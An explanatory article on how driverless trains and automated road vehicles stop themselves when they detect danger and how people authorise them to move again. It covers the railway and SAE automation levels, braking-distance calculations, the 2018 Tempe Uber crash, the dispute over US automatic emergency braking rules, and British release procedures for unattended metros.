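# Automatic Stopping and Human Takeover in Driverless Trains and Automated Road Vehicles

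## What do these arrangements consist of?

A computer, rather than a person, drives a driverless train or automated road vehicle for all or part of a journey, but people are still involved. Typically, the system brakes or stops the vehicle when it detects a danger, and a person then decides whether and how the vehicle may move again. An automatic protective action is braking, holding or stopping that a system carries out to prevent harm without waiting for a person. A release is a person's authorisation for the vehicle to move again afterwards.

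Railways have had far longer than road traffic to develop these arrangements. London Underground introduced automatic running on part of the Central line in 1964 and has carried passengers this way on the Victoria line since 1968. For road vehicles, a UN standards forum approved the first global regulations on fully automated driving only in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Those regulations are still legally a draft. Under a UN notice issued on 30 July (UN, 2026), they count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object. The European Union has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022 (European Commission, 2022).

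### Driving, protecting and supervising

Driving, protecting and supervising are separate jobs that are easy to confuse. Driving means making the vehicle go and stop where it should and, on a road, steering it. Protecting means keeping the vehicle out of danger, if necessary by overriding whoever is driving. Supervising means running the whole service by setting routes, keeping to the timetable and dealing with breakdowns.

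Many metros use separate systems for driving, protection and supervision. Automatic train operation drives the train, accelerating out of one station, coasting and braking into the next. Automatic train protection (ATP) is the safety system, which brakes the train if it exceeds its permitted speed or distance, whether a person or a machine is driving. A supervision system, with staff in a control centre, manages routes and the timetable. The early Victoria line trains separated driving from protection in a simple way. One running rail carried safety information and the other carried the commands to start and stop. The train had to receive the safety information continuously, and if it ceased, a valve tripped and the train stopped.

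Because of this division, a railway can let a computer drive without relying entirely on its driving for safety. If the computer drives the train too fast or too far, ATP applies the brakes, as it would for a human driver.

Road vehicles have no such clear division between driving and protecting. The EU rules, as reproduced in the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), divide the "dynamic driving task" into two layers. Operational functions take milliseconds, such as steering within a lane or braking for a hazard that has just appeared. Tactical functions take seconds, such as choosing a lane or deciding to overtake. Planning the trip and choosing the destination lie outside the task. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform a road vehicle's whole driving task within set conditions. Because braking for a hazard is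 part of that task, the ADS has to protect the vehicle as well as drive it. Some designs add a separate subsystem whose only purpose is to stop the vehicle, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) argues for one in vehicles that people operate over a radio link.

Makers design an automated driving system (ADS) for particular roads, weather, places and times, which together are called its operational design domain (ODD). A metro train also has such a domain, but its tracks and fences largely fix it. A car can leave its ODD by driving across a boundary, or it can end up outside its ODD without crossing one, such as when fog forms.

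### Why a stopped vehicle may not be a safe one

A safe state is a condition in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For a train, that usually means standing still with the brakes applied, because the signalling keeps other trains away from it. Equipment is fail-safe if a fault that ends its normal function also puts it into a well-defined condition in which it stays safe. The Victoria line valve was fail-safe because losing the safety signal had the same effect as an order to stop. Brettin and colleagues, who take their definitions from earlier work by Stolte and others, distinguish this from "fail-degraded" equipment, which keeps working safely at reduced performance. A train that continues to the next station at low speed after a fault would fit that description.

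Engineers use two more cautious terms for road vehicles. A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is how a vehicle that cannot continue tries to stop with the least risk. The minimal risk condition (MRC) is the stable, stopped condition the manoeuvre is meant to reach. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, gives examples of what may lead to this condition: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the ADS, departure from the ODD, or a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. The entry's definition became weaker during 2020. In January the condition was one in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised"; by June it was a stopped condition that a driver or system brings about "to reduce the risk of a crash".

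*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) states that an MRC "does not necessarily result in a safe state", so it is not the road equivalent of the train's safe state. This contradicts the EU definition of the manoeuvre, which equates minimal risk conditions with stopping "in a safe condition". The paper's reason is that "minimal" refers to the least risky option the vehicle has at that moment, which may still exceed the limit on risk that "safe" sets regardless of the options. For example, a car whose sensors fail in a tunnel without a hard shoulder may respond correctly and still stop in a live lane.

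The new UN rules allow the same gap. They use the term "mitigated risk condition", which doesn't imply that the risk is as low as possible. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in an online index of vehicle regulations, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. The guidance's examples of stopping places include the traffic lane, the shoulder, a motorway exit and the nearest parking spot, which obviously carry different risks. SAE, the engineering body whose definitions much of the industry uses, said in an April 2026 proposal, listed in the index as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the UN text doesn't require a report when a vehicle achieves the condition in an unsafe stop location, or define such a location.

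### The railway's Grades of Automation

Railways grade their automation from Grade of Automation (GoA) 0, which is driving on sight, to GoA 4, at which a train needs no staff on board. The table condenses a list of tasks from an international standard, which the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reprints in its *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024).

| Task | GoA 0 (on sight) | GoA 1 (non-automated) | GoA 2 (semi-automated) | GoA 3 (driverless) | GoA 4 (unattended) |
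|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | Staff, with points under system control | System | System | System | System |
| Safe distance between trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly under system supervision | System | System | System |
| Acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | Staff (see below) | System | System |
| Avoiding obstacles and people on the track | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
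| Doors, platform gap, safe starting | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting trains into service, watching their condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detecting and managing emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System and/or control-centre staff |

The standard assigns acceleration and braking at GoA 2 to staff, although in practice these trains start, run and stop automatically between stations. A note to the original table explains that "staff" marks who is responsible for a task, and that a technical system may still carry it out. The driver of a GoA 2 train, such as those on the Victoria line, sits in the cab, watches the track ahead, handles the doors and takes over when something goes wrong.

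The system takes over keeping trains apart first, at GoA 1, when a person still drives. It takes over watching the track much later, and handling emergencies last. Even at GoA 4, where the system does everything else, the standard allows control centre staff to deal with fire, derailment or an evacuation.

A line's grade of automation (GoA) describes how it operates, and its equipment may allow a higher grade. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987 and corresponds to GoA 3, though the regulator considers it technically capable of running at GoA 4.

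### The levels for road vehicles

SAE's scale for road vehicles runs from Level 0, with no sustained automation, to Level 5, at which an automated driving system (ADS) can drive without being limited to a particular operational design domain (ODD). The middle levels matter most for handovers, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by who must act when the automation cannot.

| SAE level | Who drives | Who must act when the automation cannot |
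|---|---|---|
| 2 | A person, with continuous help in steering and speed | The driver, at once and without waiting for a request |
| 3 | The ADS, within its ODD | The person in the driving seat, after a request from the system |
| 4 | The ADS, within its ODD | The ADS itself, by a minimal risk manoeuvre |

The person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is still its driver, even if the car steers itself along a motorway for an hour. Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, drivers "always remain responsible" for control and must monitor the road and the system permanently. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international federation of motoring clubs, distinguishes systems that help people drive, up to Level 2, from systems that drive for them, starting at Level 3.

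At Level 3, the person in the driving seat may stop watching the road but must be ready to answer a transition demand, the car's signal to take over. At Level 4, the vehicle's safety does not depend on anyone answering. People may still help a Level 4 vehicle continue its trip, and many robotaxi services rely on such help, but the vehicle must be able to stop by itself if no help comes.

The two scales match only loosely. The railway standard divides up a list of tasks, and ATP protects the train at most grades, whether a person or a system is driving. SAE's levels cover the driving task and its fallback. A Level 4 taxi company still needs people for much of what the railway standard counts as running a train, such as putting vehicles into service or talking to passengers in an emergency.

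### The people involved

In a handover, the automation passes control or a decision to a person. Handing back is the reverse. Who receives the handover depends on the system.

On a driverless railway, a controller in the control centre usually supervises the trains and may hold, release or redirect them. A controller may supervise many trains and does not drive them in normal service. At GoA 3, an attendant also travels on the train. The attendant typically works among the passengers, looks after the doors and handles emergencies, which can include driving the train by hand.

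In a Level 3 car, the person who receives the transition demand is the fallback user. Fallback users are allowed to do something else while the car drives itself, but they must return to driving when they receive the demand.

A vehicle with nobody in the driving seat needs help from people elsewhere, who can give it in two ways. Remote assistance is advice or approval from a distance for a vehicle that goes on driving itself. Remote driving is real-time steering, braking and acceleration by a person outside the vehicle. Brettin and colleagues use the example of an automated car that cannot get through a construction site, calls an operator, passes the site with the operator's help and then continues alone. The operator could assist by marking a few waypoints on a screen and leaving the car to work out how to follow them, or could drive the car through remotely with a steering wheel and pedals.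 The French ministry's paper places remote assistance at the tactical layer of the driving task, where decisions take seconds, and remote driving at the operational layer, where they take milliseconds. A delay on the radio link that an assistant barely notices can therefore be dangerous for a remote driver.

Under the EU rules, a "remote intervention operator" may not drive the vehicle, and the ADS must continue to perform the driving task. French law lets such an operator activate or deactivate the system, order, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, approve one that the system proposes, or alter the route. In the ministry's reading, the ADS remains responsible for carrying out the operator's instruction safely, even when that instruction prevails. France nevertheless requires the operator to hold a driving licence for the type of vehicle. Names for the role also vary. Kröger and Brettin note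 that German documents refer to "technical supervision" and the Swiss ordinance to an "operator".

In an override, by contrast, a person sets aside what the automation does or forbids, or the automation sets aside what a person does. A controller who forced a train to move while its sensors still reported an obstacle would be overriding the system. Releasing a train after checking the track is not an override, because the system was waiting for the controller's decision.

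### Six steps from danger to departure

Events usually follow six steps: detect, act automatically, hold, inform a person, decide and release, and resume. Suppose a metal panel has come loose in a tunnel on a GoA 4 metro line and lies across the track. The approaching train carries passengers but no staff.

1. Detect. A sensor at the front of the train registers an object in the space through which the train is about to pass. It has to do so early. At a steady deceleration *a*, a train travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. With *a* at 1 metre per second squared, that is about 62 metres from 40 km/h and about 247 metres from 80 km/h, before adding any delay in the equipment. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

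2. Act automatically. The train applies its emergency brake. Nobody has yet confirmed that the object is dangerous, or even that it is there. A harmless sheet of plastic might have had the same effect.

3. Hold. The train stands with its brakes applied and cannot start again by itself, even if the signalling would allow it to proceed. ATP keeps the following train at a distance.

4. Inform a person. An alarm sounds in the control centre. The controller learns which train has stopped and for what reason, looks at the camera images and speaks to the passengers over the intercom.

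5. Decide and release. The controller has to find out what the object is and whether it is still in the way. Here it is, so staff go into the tunnel and remove it. Once they are clear of the track, the controller releases the train. (The British regulator's principles reserve this release for a competent person with the authority to give it.) Had the panel damaged the train, the controller could have refused the release and arranged for recovery or an evacuation instead.

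6. Resume. The automation drives off, perhaps slowly at first. The release has lifted the hold and nothing more. ATP is still watching speed and distance, and if the sensor finds a second panel the train will brake again.

Deciding and releasing share a step because they go together on a well-run line, but they are separate acts. Deciding means making a judgement about the track and the train, while releasing means giving a command that the system accepts from certain people. Someone can give the command without having made the judgement, and the system may have no way to detect this.

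### Three variants

Not every danger sets off all six steps in this order. The arrangements differ most clearly in what happens if the person does nothing.

In the metro example, the train stops automatically and stays where it is until the human controller releases it. Road vehicles follow the same pattern when they reach an MRC and wait for an operator, although the human release is less firmly established for them. Kröger and Brettin note that the EU rules let a vehicle leave the MRC once the ADS's self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone, while the standard ISO 23793-1:2024 always requires human interaction before operation resumes.

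When an automatic alarm leaves the decision to a human, the vehicle keeps moving unless someone decides to stop it. Under the Office of Rail and Road's principles, a GoA 4 train that identifies a safety-critical fault in its own systems reports it to the controllers, who may stop the train immediately or let it continue and take it out of service at the next suitable opportunity. This arrangement would be a bad one for an obstacle on the track, but it makes sense for a passenger who falls ill, because help can reach a train at a platform far more easily than one in a tunnel. The principles therefore have the passenger alarm hold a train at a platform until a controller resets it. Between stations, the alarm alerts the controllers, who direct the train to stop at the next suitable point.

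In the remaining variant, the system sends a request to a person and stops the vehicle automatically if no one answers. The French ministry describes an example in a draft decree on automated urban shuttles. A passenger presses a button or pulls a handle to send a stop request to a remote operator. If the shuttle is at a station or just leaving one, it stops at once. Elsewhere it stops as soon as it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and after 30 seconds at the latest, unless the operator acknowledges the request first, which cancels the automatic stop. This gives the operator a short time to judge whether stopping there would be worse than going on. If the operator is busy or the link is down, the shuttle still stops.

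The transition demand in a Level 3 car can work in the same way. The car prompts the fallback user to take over while it continues to drive, and a user who responds becomes the driver. If the user does not respond, a car with an automatic fallback begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and may stop in its lane.

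## Why does the automatic action come before the human decision?

In the tunnel example, the train braked before anyone knew what lay on the track. The system should act at once, before a person decides, if three premises hold. First, a danger can leave less time than a person needs to judge it. Second, engineers can choose in advance an action, usually braking, that lowers the risk in nearly all such cases. Third, a needless stop does less harm than a missed danger, because a controller can end a stop after a delay but can't reverse a collision. A person can judge the situation after the vehicle has stopped, when there is usually time to find out what happened.

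### How much time a danger leaves

The braking distance in the tunnel example left out the distance a vehicle covers before its brakes act. For a speed *v*, a deceleration *a* and a delay *t* between detecting the danger and braking, the total is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

The values in the table are illustrative and do not describe any particular train or car.

| Vehicle | Who or what applies the brakes | Delay | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total (rounded) |
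|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train at 80 km/h, braking at 1 m/s² | Automatic system | 1 s | 22 m | 247 m | 269 m |
| The same train | Controller | 15 s | 333 m | 247 m | 580 m |
| Car at 50 km/h, braking at 8 m/s² | Automatic system | 0.3 s | 4 m | 12 m | 16 m |
| The same car | Attentive driver | 1.5 s | 21 m | 12 m | 33 m |
| The same car | Person who has stopped watching the road | 5 s | 69 m | 12 m | 82 m |

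At 80 km/h, the train would reach an obstacle 269 metres ahead in about 12 seconds. Automatic braking just stops the train in time, but a controller who needs 15 seconds would still be looking at the camera image when the train hit.

The same formula gives the time a person has to decide. If the danger is detected at a distance *D*, that time is *D*/*v* − *v*/2*a*, or about 7 seconds for an obstacle 400 metres ahead of this train. Similarly, ATP continuously checks the train's speed against a braking curve that ends where the train must stop.

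Small delays in braking can greatly increase the impact speed, because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres. If an obstacle is 33 metres ahead of the car, a driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds stops just short of it, but one who brakes after 2 seconds hits it at about 38 km/h.

The human delays in the table are assumptions, and a later section gives measured takeover times. The premise also fails for dangers that develop slowly, such as the equipment faults that the British principles leave to a controller's judgement.

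### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental ADS. An operator sat in the driving seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

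| Time before impact | What the data show |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg. The ADS classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path. |
| 5.2 s | Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object. The ADS predicts that it will stay where it is. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 s | The ADS classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane. |
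| 1.5 s | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The ADS plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 s | She is a bicycle directly in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible. The ADS suppresses braking for one second. |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends. An alert sounds and the ADS plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel. |

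The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had been traveling at almost 45 mph and had slowed only because its route included a right turn just ahead. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The ADS detected Herzberg early enough but took 4.4 seconds to determine that she was in danger. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

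Uber had built in the one-second suppression deliberately. It told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The suppression applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt increase in braking. During that second, the ADS checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. But the operator received no alert when the suppression began.

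After the second had passed, the ADS would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, even though the person had already failed to act, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe. In an emergency, Uber's design therefore put the human decision before the automatic action.

Removing the suppression alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. The ADS could increase its deceleration by at most 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The software had lost more time earlier, while it was reclassifying her.

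Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking (AEB) whenever its ADS was driving. AEB is a driver-assistance function that brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver has not responded. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere, and that the brake module could not prioritize one system if both sent commands. These problems were real, but Uber's ADS did not replace everything the factory system could do.

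### Could the operator have prevented it?

An attentive operator probably could have prevented the crash. NTSB investigators found nothing that blocked the view, and the street lighting was sufficient. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash site. The investigators calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time.

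This estimate seems cautious because it appears to subtract the whole time needed to stop from the time to impact, although a braking car covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed. The formula above gives about 2.7 seconds with the investigators' own figures for speed and braking.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

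The Tempe crash therefore supports the claim that designers cannot count on an attentive driver's reaction time when they assign someone to watch a machine that rarely fails. It doesn't show that the danger arose too fast for anyone to react. The investigators described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the poorer monitoring that sets in when people supervise automation. In the research they reviewed, people detected failures less often when failures were rare. A more reliable ADS may thus leave its human monitor less ready when it does fail. Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the ADS driving.

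The investigators concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road and monitor the ADS. They found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, the company had gone from two operators per car to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. The Yavapai County Attorney had taken over the charging decision because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, and found no basis for holding the company criminally liable in a March 2019 letter (Yavapai County Attorney, 2019). Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, Reuters). She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation,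 according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

### Does braking lower the risk?

Volvo simulated what its factory system would have done in Tempe, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. With no response from a driver, AEB avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In the 17 successful runs, the car did not have to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

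The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product, but two outside tests cited by NTSB investigators support the same conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, reproduced the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European car assessment programme, found that a Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 60 km/h, somewhat below the speed of the car in Tempe. The factory system would therefore very likely have reduced the harm, but it is less certain that it would have prevented the collision.

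Volvo's system gives the driver a chance to respond first. In the simulation, a warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, so the driver had 1.1 seconds to respond. This resembles the French shuttle's stop request, but with a far shorter deadline. Giving a person the first chance is harmless as long as the system can still act in time if the person doesn't respond. Uber's one-second suppression began when there was no longer time to wait, and the car travelled nearly 19 metres during it.

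Braking is easiest to prescribe in advance on a railway, because a train cannot steer and the signalling keeps other trains from running into it from behind. A car that brakes may be hit by following traffic, and it may be able to swerve instead, though perhaps into somebody else. Even for a train, stopping at once is wrong for some dangers, such as a passenger falling ill between stations. An action that is right before a collision may also be wrong after it, and a later section describes an automatic manoeuvre that injured someone further.

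### What a needless stop costs

The choice between braking and carrying on can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a detected danger is real, *M* the cost of missing a real danger, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. If braking prevents the harm completely, it is the better choice whenever

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*)

If a missed danger is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, the system should brake as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. If braking prevents only half of the harm, the threshold roughly doubles. Both thresholds are so low that a well-designed system may make many needless stops for each collision it prevents.

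That is tolerable if *C* is small. On a metro, a needless stop mostly causes delay, although hard braking can throw standing passengers off their feet. On a fast road, a needless stop can cause the kind of accident the system should prevent.

The clearest complaints about false activations of automatic emergency braking (AEB) involve heavy trucks. In May 2023, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that AEB had activated with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks had stopped completely in a travel lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to *NHTSA*, an article in Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. Drivers who commented on a proposed rule blamed false activations on shadows from overpasses and guardrails on curves. Land Line's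 *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a truck that jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway when its emergency brakes came on for no reason.

This evidence shows that false braking happens and can be dangerous, but not how often it happens. Calculating a rate from the eighteen complaints would require the number of trucks and the distance they covered, and the magazine represents drivers who largely oppose the mandate. The experience of trucks also does not transfer directly to cars, which are far lighter and do not jackknife unless they are towing something.

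Uber's later tests at low speed suggest that its fear of false alarms may have been exaggerated. After the crash, the company removed the suppression, let the ADS brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up. It also moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's AEB could stay on. Uber told NTSB investigators that false alarms had not increased. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is little evidence of how often false alarms would occur at 45 mph.

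### The dispute over automatic emergency braking in cars

The same trade-off is at the centre of a dispute in the United States over how well automatic emergency braking (AEB) must perform in ordinary cars. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to make AEB standard, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95 per cent of its vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

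In May 2024, NHTSA issued a standard, FMVSS 127, for all new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The regulator estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Boursorama reports that the regulator put the annual cost at $354 million and the net benefits at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes.

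After manufacturers petitioned against the standard, NHTSA made limited corrections in November 2024, including one to the test with a partly hidden pedestrian, and denied the other requests (Federal Register, *federal motor vehicle safety standards automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' association, went to court in January 2025. It considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and predicts that cars built to meet the standard would drive erratically.

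The stopping formula helps to explain why automatic braking is harder at high speed. With the illustrative values used earlier, a car travelling at 50 km/h (31 mph) must start to react 16 metres from a stationary vehicle. The distance rises to about 56 metres at 62 mph and about 113 metres at 90 mph. At higher speeds, the system therefore has to decide whether to brake while the object is further away and the sensors provide less information about it. Waiting for better evidence may make the car brake too late, while acting without it may make the car brake for shadows.

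On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking (AEB) deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which AEB had difficulty at high speeds and in low light. Conditions in Tempe were broadly the same, with a dark street and a car travelling at almost 45 mph. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, but Land Line quotes the agency as arguing that manufacturers might be unable to certify their vehicles by 2029 and so be barred from selling them.

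The delay is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, though some trade outlets presented the delay as settled, as in FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. The proposal would give small manufacturers until 2032 and add a procedure for checking that AEB can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. According to *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*, from the consumer site SlashGear, the agency is inviting data on whether the mandate is practical and might reconsider it if unexpected braking proves a significant danger.

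## How does a driverless train stop itself, and who lets it move again?

Automatic train protection (ATP) stops a driverless train that is about to run too fast or too far. Sensors also stop it for dangers the signalling cannot detect, such as a metal panel on the track or a door someone has opened between stations. A person has to release the train after most of these stops, but when ATP has applied the brakes, it sometimes releases them itself once the train is back within its limits.

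### How automatic train protection works

The signalling must lock the route and confirm that no other train is on it before it gives the train a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a particular point. That point is called the end of authority and may be a red signal, a buffer stop or the start of a section that another train occupies.

A computer on the train combines this authority with the speed limits along the route. Where several limits apply to the same stretch, the lowest one counts. The computer then works backwards from the end of authority and finds, for each distance, the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time. Together these speeds form the braking curve. For a deceleration *a*, a delay *t* before the brakes act and a remaining distance *s*, rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives

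*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*as*) − *at*

The table applies this to a train that brakes at 1 m/s² after a delay of 1 second.

| Distance to the end of authority | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 300 m | 85 km/h |
| 100 m | 47 km/h |
| 50 m | 33 km/h |
| 20 m | 19 km/h |

Real systems calculate with weaker braking than the train normally achieves, because the rails may be wet. They also allow for gradients and errors in the train's measured position.

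As the train moves, the computer keeps comparing the train's speed with the curve. The European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard ATP for European main lines, warns a driver who exceeds the permitted speed and applies the brakes if the excess grows. A GoA 4 train has no driver to warn, so the automatic driving system has to keep the speed below the curve by itself.

If the train was going too fast, ETCS can release the brakes once the speed is back within the limit. If the train has passed its end of authority, ETCS stops it and holds it until a driver acknowledges what has happened. On a driverless railway, someone else has to acknowledge it.

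ATP must also stop the train when equipment fails. On most trains, compressed air in a pipe or current in an electrical loop holds the brakes off along the whole train, so the brakes come on if the pipe bursts or the current fails. Losing contact with the signalling is also safe. Some systems brake at once, while others let the train continue to the end of the authority it already holds but do not extend that authority.

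### Other dangers that stop an unattended train

ATP protects a train using only the signalling data, which mainly covers other trains, points and speed limits. IEC 62267, the standard for automated urban lines, sets out the Grades of Automation. At GoA 4, the standard also makes the system responsible for obstacles, doors and safe starting.

The Office of Rail and Road's July 2024 principles describe how a GoA 4 train in Britain should behave when one of these things goes wrong. They supplement the risk assessment that British law requires from the operator. When a technical system replaces a person, the regulator expects it to be at least as safe as the person.

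| What happens | What the system does by itself | What must happen before movement resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The train detects an obstacle ahead | Brakes to a stop, with the emergency brake if necessary | An authorised person records the cause and its resolution, and releases the train |
| The train derails | Brakes to a stop and alerts controllers | Staff recover the train |
| Somebody opens a door without authorisation | Makes an emergency stop, alerts controllers and cuts the electrical supply | As for an obstacle |
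| Sensors detect an obstacle at the platform while a train is leaving | Makes an emergency stop, sounds an alarm in the control room and keeps the next train out | Authorised people identify, resolve and record the reason, and reset the system |
| A passenger uses an alarm while part of the train is still in the platform | Stops the train, even if it comes to rest outside the platform | Controllers reset the alarm |

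(The entry on recovering a derailed train is an inference, since the principles give no separate release procedure for it.)

The rule on obstacle detection applies only where safety requires it and as far as reasonably practicable. An enclosed line with platform barriers may therefore need less obstacle detection than an open one. Where a train has sensors for this, they should detect obstacles further ahead as its speed rises. The rule on derailment has neither limit and also covers depots.

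A derailed train may block the neighbouring track, so the alert has to reach the controllers in time for them or the system to stop other trains. Similarly, if someone has fallen beside a departing train, the controllers or the system have to stop that train and also keep the next one out of the platform, because it may be two minutes behind.

Before it starts, a GoA 4 train needs both a movement authority and positive confirmation that it is safe to move. At a platform, the doors must be closed and locked, no emergency alarm can be outstanding, and nothing can be in the gap beside the train or on the track ahead. Between stations, the train must confirm that it is in a safe condition. If no confirmation comes within a set time, the operator treats the train as having failed in service and begins to recover it.

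### What a release requires

Before releasing a train stopped by an obstacle, the authorised person must record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to continue. They must make the same record after an unauthorised door opening, or when doors have failed to close several times and need a manual reset.

The record partly addresses the problem that someone can order the train to move without having judged the situation, because a controller who has to write down a cause must at least have thought about one. But the record does not prove that anyone looked at the track, and the principles do not prescribe how the controller should establish the cause.

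The controller has to state that the cause of a stop has been resolved, even when the controller can only guess what it was. For example, a sensor may have reacted to a plastic bag that has since blown away, or to nothing at all. An operator would need a separate rule for stops that nobody can explain. One option would be to let the train proceed slowly enough for its sensors to stop it before it hits anything still there.

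The principles already allow such a slow run after an accident on the line. Once a competent person has declared the section fit for use, the first train may pass through it in a restricted automatic mode that lets it stop before hitting an obstacle. If automatic operation has been stopped for more than 24 hours, a train without passengers must first check the entire line.

Even after a release, the train still needs a movement authority and its own confirmation that it can move safely. If something obstructs the doors, the principles forbid any reset that would let the train move, even by human intervention. (A later section deals with staff who bypass a door interlock.)

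### Alarms that leave the decision to controllers

A passenger alarm holds a train at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the controllers, who choose where the train stops. If someone uses the alarm on a platform when no train is there, the next train enters slowly enough for its obstacle detection to stop it. In each case, pictures from the relevant cameras appear on the controller's screen immediately.

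Continuing to a station makes it easier for help to reach the train, which is especially important in a fire. If a burning train stops in a tunnel, smoke can fill the space around it, and passengers may have to climb down to the track or walk along a narrow ledge. Some will be unable to do either. At a platform, they can walk out through the doors, and firefighters can come down the stairs. So although stopping at once lowers the risk from an obstacle, it can raise the risk from a fire.

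An evacuation between stations also affects other trains. When passengers force a door open, the power goes off and controllers may have to stop every approaching train. Those trains may then be stuck in tunnels too, with their passengers wondering whether to get out. Operators therefore need an evacuation plan, with timings, for every part of the line, and the plan should avoid keeping people on a stationary train for long.

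If the controllers failed to react to an alarm between stations, the train would presumably run on to its next scheduled stop. The starting conditions would hold it there, because they don't allow a train to leave a platform with an alarm outstanding. Reaching that stop would take at most a minute and a half on a metro with stations 1 kilometre apart and an average speed of 40 km/h, but up to 15 minutes on a main line with stations 30 kilometres apart and an average speed of 120 km/h. With the same alarm logic, a controller's inattention would therefore matter much more on the main line.

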